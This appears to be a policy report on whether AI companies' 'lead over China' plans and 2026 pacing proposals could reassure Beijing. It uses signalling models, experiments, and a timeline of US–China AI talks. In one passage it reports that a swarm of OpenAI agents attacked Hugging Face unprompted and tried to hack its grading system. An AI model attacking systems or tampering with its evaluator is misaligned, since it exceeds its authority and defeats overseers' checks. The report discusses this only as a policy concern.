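| The "lead first" plan | 50% | 90% | 0.27 |
| The plan, then a cheap pledge | 90% | 80% | 0.29 |
| The plan, then a costly act | 70% | 10% | 0.72 |

How much trust China needs before it cooperates depends on what it could gain or lose. Suppose China gets 4 if both sides cooperate, 3 if it defects while the coalition cooperates, 2 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the coalition defects. Suppose also that a coalition seeking security would cooperate and one seeking domination would not. If *p* is the probability China assigns to the coalition seeking security, cooperating is worth 4*p* on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Cooperating is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, so China would cooperate after the costly act but not after the pledge.

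China wouldn't have cooperated at 0.40 either, so the plan didn't destroy an existing willingness to cooperate, but it did make trust harder to earn. Before the plan, an act three times as likely to come from a security-seeker as from a domination-seeker would have brought China to the threshold. Afterwards, the act has to be 5.4 times as likely.

The threshold can also change. If a long lead left China so exposed that its payoff from being exploited fell from 0 to −2, China would need trust above 0.8, and the costly act in the table would no longer be enough.

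The calculation assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that a coalition of either type is just as likely to make the pledge, or take the step that requires a sacrifice, whether or not it has published the plan. Real signals are rarely independent. Under this assumption, 15 easy pledges in a row would raise China's trust from 0.27 to above 0.67, but Beijing learns hardly more from a promise repeated 15 times than from one made once.

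The same doubt applies to the costly act. An actor seeking domination that has just announced its plan may see a need to calm China. If that raised its chance of taking the act from 10% to 30%, China's trust would rise only to 0.46, and China would refuse to cooperate.

### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people respond to signals as Kydd expected. They recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University and paid them based on how well they did. A computer paired the players at random and made each one "benign" or "hostile". Benign players earned most when both cooperated, while hostile players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type but not their partner's. They knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three.

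Each pair played two rounds. The first was worth anywhere from one-fifth as much to twice as much as the second. Between rounds, the players guessed each other's type and said how sure they were. The sessions produced 8,046 observations.

Costlier signals reassured players more, as Kydd expected. When the first round was worth least, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. When it was worth most, they made nearly 85%, and players trusted a cooperative partner more. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were moderate.

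But even then they often failed. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, close to the 0.27 in the worked example, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time at middling stakes. When the chance was two in three, such pairs still failed at least 46% of the time. Many players were more suspicious than the evidence justified, and it cost them money. In one version of the game, a benign player would have earned an average of $0.91 by cooperating in the first round, compared with $0.65 by defecting.

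The experiment tested students playing for small sums, not Chinese leaders, and Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might reason better. Officials also have more evidence than one previous move, including history, intelligence and inspections. But the students knew exactly what each move meant and cost, while Chinese officials would have to work out whether an American pause in training was a concession, a technical delay or a trick. The experiment suggests that a single well-chosen gesture would probably not be enough to reassure a rival, even if both governments were sincere.

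### Do the plans destroy credibility?

One argument for doubting the reassurances is that the same people wrote the plans to outpace China. Amodei, for example, has given an assurance about medicine but has also hoped for an "eternal 1991". A Chinese reader who sees both statements has good reason to give more weight to the second, threatening one, because someone who only wanted security would be less likely to make it.

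A plan can also change how a rival interprets later concessions. Because the entente strategy already includes generous offers, Beijing could see an invitation to safety talks as the next step of the plan rather than a departure from it.

Ideological differences also make reassurance harder to believe. Jervis pointed out that cooperation is riskier when a state could lose its sovereignty, and that extreme differences in values make the potential loss greater. The Communist Party can't easily risk trusting people who have imagined giving China's citizens an AI tool for removing it from power.

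Talk of a race may also help create one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to join if the idea of a race takes hold. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, worries that such language is pushing the two countries further into a cycle of mistrust.

There are three main reasons to think the damage is limited. One is that China can sometimes cooperate without trusting anyone. Jervis noted that inspections give early warning of cheating, and that breaking a large deal into small steps limits what either side can lose at each step. Both reduce the harm from being exploited. In the worked example, if inspections raised China's payoff from being exploited from 0 to 1, China would need trust of only 0.5 to cooperate. If they raised it to 1.7, China would need only 0.23 and could cooperate even after reading the plan,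 without thinking any better of the coalition.

This is the best answer to the claim that Amodei has made himself unbelievable. But it depends on inspections that work, and counting chips in a data centre is easier than finding out what a company trained on them. Inspections also can't show what a government will want in five years. Jervis observed that even leaders who sincerely want peace can't bind their successors.

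Another reason is that Beijing may already have known. In September 2022, three weeks before the broad chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other technologies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an *Axios* column in which journalists recalled private talks with senior Biden officials. Those officials had said they weighed every move on AI by whether it would keep China from getting there first.

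If China had already taken the controls and such remarks into account in setting its trust at 0.4, a company essay making the same argument would change that trust little. Suppose that, with the controls in place, 80% of security-seekers and 90% of domination-seekers would publish a "lead first" plan. China's trust would then fall only to 0.37.

The third reason is that Amodei's record could help him if he asked Americans to accept restraint. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found in survey experiments that hawkish leaders are better placed at home than dovish ones to start a reconciliation with an enemy. In an experiment described by Good Authority, a political science website, making a peaceful gesture towards China rather than keeping the status quo raised disapproval of a dovish American president by 35 percentage points, but of a hawkish one by only 12.

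Amodei isn't a president, but American politicians would find it hard to dismiss him as soft on China, which might help get an agreement through Congress. This doesn't show that the Chinese would believe him, because the respondents were judging their own leader. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, later argued that hawks who make friendly gestures may face a disadvantage abroad that offsets their advantage at home. So an agreement might need a hawk's support in Washington, but Beijing might need some reason other than the hawk's word to trust it.

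The plans have probably damaged the companies' credibility somewhat, but they haven't destroyed it. Reassurances that rest on a company's good intentions were already weak, and the plans affect these most. They matter least for agreements that each side can check.

### Accidents and domination

The coalition might want to reassure China about two dangers. One is that an American company will lose control of its AI and harm everyone, including China. The other is that the company will keep control and help the United States dominate China. The plans affect these reassurances differently.

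China can believe a promise to avoid accidents without believing in American goodwill. Even a government bent on domination would want its AI to obey it, so Beijing can expect some precautions whatever Washington intends. Its doubts would be about competence and haste, since a company that says it must beat China has a reason to cut corners. Beijing could ask for evidence that the company hasn't done so, such as test results or accident reports.

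This is why cooperation on accidents may be possible between governments that distrust each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. This would happen only if each government thought that the danger was real and that winning the race wouldn't protect it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) explains that even joint safety research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose secret information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. These risks are more serious for some subjects than others, so the two countries could agree to work on some problems and avoid others.

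According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. But the two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. Contact between researchers is useful for understanding accidents, but it is weak evidence about whether a government seeks domination, because a hostile government could allow it without giving up much.

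Reassurance about accidents can even make the fear of domination worse. If an American company proved that its most capable model always followed orders, Beijing could worry less about a runaway model and more about who was giving the orders. To calm that fear, the coalition would have to show that it had given up certain capabilities, or at least agree to limits that China could check, since a promise of careful testing wouldn't help.

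### A company's intentions and Washington's

Even if Beijing believed Amodei, it would still have to guess what the US government would do with his company's models. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could make Anthropic cut off its foreign users overnight. Presidents also change their minds, as happened twice in 2025 over the H20 chip. A company can make believable promises about its own conduct, such as which customers it will serve or which tests it will run, but it can't promise that the United States won't use AI to coerce China.

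This weakens Amodei's reassurances but also his threats, because his coalition is still only a proposal. Chinese officials would learn more about Washington's intentions from licensing decisions, defence budgets and the bills in Congress.

American companies also have commercial reasons to talk about China. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it was widely known in Washington that almost any proposal could succeed if it mentioned China. Transformer grants that some people who talk of a race sincerely believe in it, but says that others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. If companies with very different motives all warn about China, Beijing can infer less about any one company's motives from its warning.

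Amodei's case is harder to discount in this way, because some of his positions on China cost his company money. He has also helped shape the American debate, and American officials might one day adopt more of his plan. It would be sensible for Chinese officials to conclude that he is sincere and may become influential, but doesn't speak for the American government.

Reassurance about domination therefore has to come mainly from Washington. Companies could help by building tools that let each side check the other, opening their own operations to outsiders, or supporting a treaty that would also limit them. Embedded evaluators are a step in this direction, though a Chinese official would ask who chose them and whether they could report to anyone outside the United States.

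### What hostile descriptions do to public support

Hostile language could also make voters at home less willing to accept an agreement. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, raised this worry in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), citing a study that linked negative descriptions of adversaries to public resistance to cooperation. He thought that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", and that such words would also put pressure on America and its allies. He suggested talking instead about dangers both sides recognise, as the superpowers did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

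*The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) reports an experiment that matches this description. In late 2018, the researchers recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. All read that America's top general and the CIA director wanted to cooperate with Iran to defeat the terrorist group ISIS in Syria. They also read about a fictional senator who had once opposed cooperating with Iran and now supported it.

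For half of the respondents, the senator had earlier said simply that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. For the others, he had said that "a messianic apocalyptic cult" ran Iran and that an agreement with it would be like one with the devil. Ghosn and Bayram also varied whether he was a Republican or a Democrat, then asked respondents to rate their support for cooperation from 1 to 4.

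| Senator's earlier words | Average support | Estimated chance of strong support | Estimated chance of strong opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, opposed cooperation without insults | 2.85 | 20% | 7% |
| Republican, used dehumanising language | 2.45 | 9% | 16% |

When a Democrat had used the same language, the estimated chance of strong support was 13% and of strong opposition 11%. The senator had opposed cooperation and then changed his mind in every version, so the difference comes from the insults rather than from his reversal.

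However, the experiment was about Iran, and its language was much harsher than Amodei's. Comparing a government to the devil implies that no one should deal with it, while calling it authoritarian describes its political system. The respondents were also Americans judging a senator, and the experiment measured their support for cooperation, not whether Iranians believed the offer. Leaders who use such harsh language can still make deals. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed a missile treaty with it.

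An older experiment tested a message much closer to Amodei's and found almost no effect. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey published in January 2019, Americans read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article saying the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar one from the physicist Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity.

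The "stay ahead" article barely changed respondents' views on cooperating with China or investing in military AI. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military investment by 27%. But all respondents had already read about an arms race, so the "stay ahead" article may have added little. Americans' views of China and of AI may also have changed in the years since. Respondents saw no great conflict between competing and cooperating. Of those who wanted the United States to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted it to invest more in military AI.

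*How promise-breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US–China trade cooperation* reports survey experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China. In both countries, people reacted more strongly to rhetoric about a trading partner's past bad behaviour than to rhetoric about its good behaviour. If the same is true of AI, a friendly paragraph at the end of a hostile essay won't cancel out the rest, and Chinese accusations against American companies will do similar harm in China.

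The public may not put much pressure on the American or Chinese government to reach an agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

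## Did the 2026 proposals to slow AI development reassure China?

Nothing Chinese officials said or did in public suggests that the proposals reassured them. In September 2026 Amodei, who had spent two years calling for a lead over China, asked the industry to slow down and said a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Officials and state newspapers in Beijing mostly treated this as a new way of holding China back. The US and Chinese governments did begin talks on AI that month, but their presidents had already agreed to the talks in May.

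Amodei was writing mainly for American companies and officials, so he may not have been trying to reassure China. But the last step of his plan requires China to take part, which it is unlikely to do unless it believes at least some of what he says.

### From a pause to pacing

In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In February 2026 he talked about a slowdown by both the United States and China that each could verify, a month after writing that he saw no way to persuade autocracies to stop building AI.

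The word "pacing" comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July. That same month, Anthropic was asking Washington for tighter export controls because it thought distillation was helping Chinese companies catch up quickly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). So Beijing had already heard the calls for pacing and for tighter controls, from different people, before Amodei combined them in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

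Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind over the summer. AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked, and tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

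### The three steps

Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. It doesn't require companies to stop training models.

Companies can take the first step alone. Each would admit a team of embedded evaluators from an outside body such as METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees and would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei pointed out that bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of its competitors.

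In the second step, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

In the third step, the governments of the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with China could begin before the companies had agreed on anything.

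### Why slow down and pull ahead at once?

The same essay asked for several measures that China opposes. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei wanted the government to refuse China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies kept a lead "as large as possible". Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he called the period when AI would matter most geopolitically.

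Amodei joined the two requests because, as he had said in January, a lead gives democracies room to slow down. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing would provide that time without sacrificing the American lead.

However, the American lead leaves little room for a slowdown. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, measured by public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. This brings the lead to about nine months. If American companies took a year longer than planned and China kept its current pace, China would end up about three months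 ahead.

ChinaTalk doesn't think China would keep developing AI at the same speed if American companies slowed down. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers distil American models, copy methods that others have proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after it first goes on sale. They would lose some of this help in an American slowdown.

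ChinaTalk bases its numbers on an estimate by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which on its own should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months. If American companies tested each new model for six extra months before releasing it, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for a new model to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

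Limiting how much compute American companies may use would reduce their lead by more, but halving their compute might reduce it by only a little over three months. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about a quarter of that. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every doubling matters equally. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own without losing the lead, and wouldn't necessarily need an agreement with China.

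Part of the argument depends on distillation continuing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, China will learn less from American models, so the American lead would already be longer, but delaying a release would do less to slow China.

ChinaTalk's conclusion should make a slowdown easier to defend in Washington. It also makes a slowdown less reassuring to Beijing, because America would give up little by slowing down. Chinese companies might even see delayed releases as another thing America was withholding from them.

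### OpenAI's pledge and the November sequel

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal soon after he published it. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators. When Trump rejected a slowdown, Altman suggested that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

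OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators makes Anthropic's more useful, because evaluators admitted to only one company can't report on what its competitors are doing. But OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival, and if it had refused, it could have expected voters and regulators at home to ask why. That is reason enough to make the promise, so the promise is little evidence of how OpenAI views China.

Critics doubted that the essay was as selfless as it sounded. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to go public and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. A rule that slowed every company down would also protect the leader. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, noted that Amodei had told CBS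 News he had "a hawkish position on China" in the same week he was asking for coordination with Beijing.

By the time Amodei published a sequel at the end of November, embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He now wanted Congress to write pacing into law. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing itself.

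The sequel is more definite about the third step of his plan, both that the United States should talk to China and that export controls should stay in place during the talks. In September he wanted governments to "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments". In November he wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and in a footnote he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents.

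According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered the worry that China would overtake a slower America by arguing that there were other ways to restrain China and that America's lead was already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also asked Congress to pass the three chip measures in the defence bill.

His outline for legislation is about what American companies must do. It doesn't settle whether China would get anything in return for slowing down, which is what an official in Beijing would most want to know. "Holding the line" suggests that China would not get more chips.

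### Which acts could Beijing believe?

The companies have done more than publish essays. The table lists what they had done, promised or proposed by early December 2026.

| Act | Cost to the company | Can China observe it? | Accidents or domination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling for coordination with China | Very little | Yes | Mainly accidents |
| Keeping Mythos Preview from the public (Anthropic) | Lost sales | Yes, but not how the chosen partners use it | Misuse by hackers, but it may increase fears of domination |
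| Admitting embedded evaluators (Anthropic) | Less secrecy, and a risk that outsiders report embarrassing incidents | It can see that they exist, but learns only what they publish | Accidents |
| Promising to admit them (OpenAI) | Much the same once they start work | It can see the promise | Accidents |
| Backing a legal speed limit (Anthropic) | Little now, perhaps a lot if Congress passes one | It could read the law, but not check research inside companies | Mainly accidents |
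| Slowing the gains in capability (proposed) | Possibly large, but less if competitors slow down too | It can see release dates, but not unreleased models | Mainly accidents, and domination only if the lead shrinks |

Embedded evaluators are the most substantial step already under way. A company that was cutting corners on safety would not want outsiders watching how it trains its models, so admitting them is fair evidence that it takes accidents seriously. But it reveals almost nothing about whether the company wants to help the United States dominate China, since a company with that aim could welcome the same checks.

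Evaluators would be more useful to Beijing if it could read their findings. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so Chinese experts could learn from that incident without relying on OpenAI's account. Companies could let evaluators publish more of their findings, or admit evaluators from countries that both governments trust. Evaluators are also supposed to report serious incidents, and the two governments have agreed to alert each other to them. If Washington used the hotline to pass on what the evaluators found, Beijing would hear about a dangerous failure even when the company wanted to keep it quiet.

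Reassuring China about domination would take something else, such as a promise to relax some chip controls if China also slowed down and let others verify that it had. An American government bent on domination would give up part of its advantage by keeping such a promise. The promise would also be risky for any other American government if the checks were poor. Amodei's November wording rules out the most obvious version of such an offer.

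### What the governments did

The US and Chinese governments had begun discussing AI without the companies. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start official talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the talks would go better if the two countries discussed chips in separate meetings.

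Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said on 7 September, five days before Amodei's essay, that the two countries were in contact about AI. She was answering a question about reports that the dialogue might take place within weeks, which it did, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that officials held it under the two countries' arrangements for economic and trade talks, which also cover tariffs and investment. Sun had recommended keeping the AI dialogue separate from such talks.

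Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month. They agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November on the technology's risks and benefits, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese statements continued to call it AI.

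Two weeks after complaining of fearmongering, China's Foreign Ministry was friendlier about the official talks. On 28 September its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep discussing AI with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, which is hard to reconcile with a coalition in which democracies write the standards.

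On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted. In prepared remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Most of these aims concern accidents. He also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

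The Commerce Department's rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad came next, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead on 19 November. Xi asked the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

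Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported his words alongside Xinhua's, which mentioned human control of AI in general but not military decisions. No written statement from the meeting included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If both armed forces kept to it, the agreement would do more to calm fears of domination than anything the companies have offered, because it would limit how each country could use its best AI against the other. But it has no published text, and neither side has a way to check that the other is complying.

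The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough. By early December, the next chance for one was that month's Group of 20 summit in Miami. China's ambassador to South Korea said Xi was very likely to attend, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the trade truce that the talks depend on runs until 10 January 2027.

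### Did the companies make a difference?

The presidents had agreed on a dialogue four months before the essay, and diplomats were already discussing it, so the companies probably didn't persuade China to talk. *China Daily* did recommend the planned talks in its editorial on the essay, as Tom's Hardware reported, but its government had already decided to hold them.

It is also hard to show that the essay did harm. China held the first round of talks and agreed to the incident channel within two weeks of its complaints. If Amodei's words had offended Beijing enough to change its policy, September would have been the time to cancel or delay the talks. Lorenzo Falcucci had warned in his letter to The Straits Times that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such language. China did negotiate, though with the US government and on a narrower subject than a slowdown. He may still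 prove right about a slowdown, which neither government has proposed.

The essay may have helped indirectly. It came out 12 days before the White House summit was scheduled and made AI safety front-page news, which could have encouraged the leaders to announce something. Altman was reportedly invited to the state dinner for Xi, so at least one of the companies had a chance to make its case in person. But Trump had publicly refused to slow down, and the agreement mainly carried out what the two sides had planned in the spring.

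Beijing's treatment of Trump suggests that it cares more about getting American chips than about slowing AI development. Trump wants no slowdown and opposes worldwide rules on AI, yet Xi met him at the airport in Shenzhen, a courtesy Xi had shown no other foreign leader since taking power. An economist told The Straits Times that Trump was "Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls. Trump had also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, citing a Fox News interview. His position seems to suit Beijing better than that of Amodei, who offers to slow down but wants to withhold the chips. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the essay, though, because Trump can decide what America sells and Amodei can't.

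The companies' statements most likely made no visible difference to what the two governments did. The statements probably did some harm among Chinese engineers and commentators, many of whom already distrusted Anthropic, and they gave state newspapers material to quote.

A record of the AI talks could change this judgement, but neither government has published one, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese negotiators brought up the essay, asked about embedded evaluators or treated American restraint as a reason for their own. Surveys of Chinese officials or AI experts from before and after September might show whether their trust in the companies rose or fell. It would also help to know whether any Chinese developer had delayed a model for safety reasons, or admitted outside evaluators, because an American company did so first.
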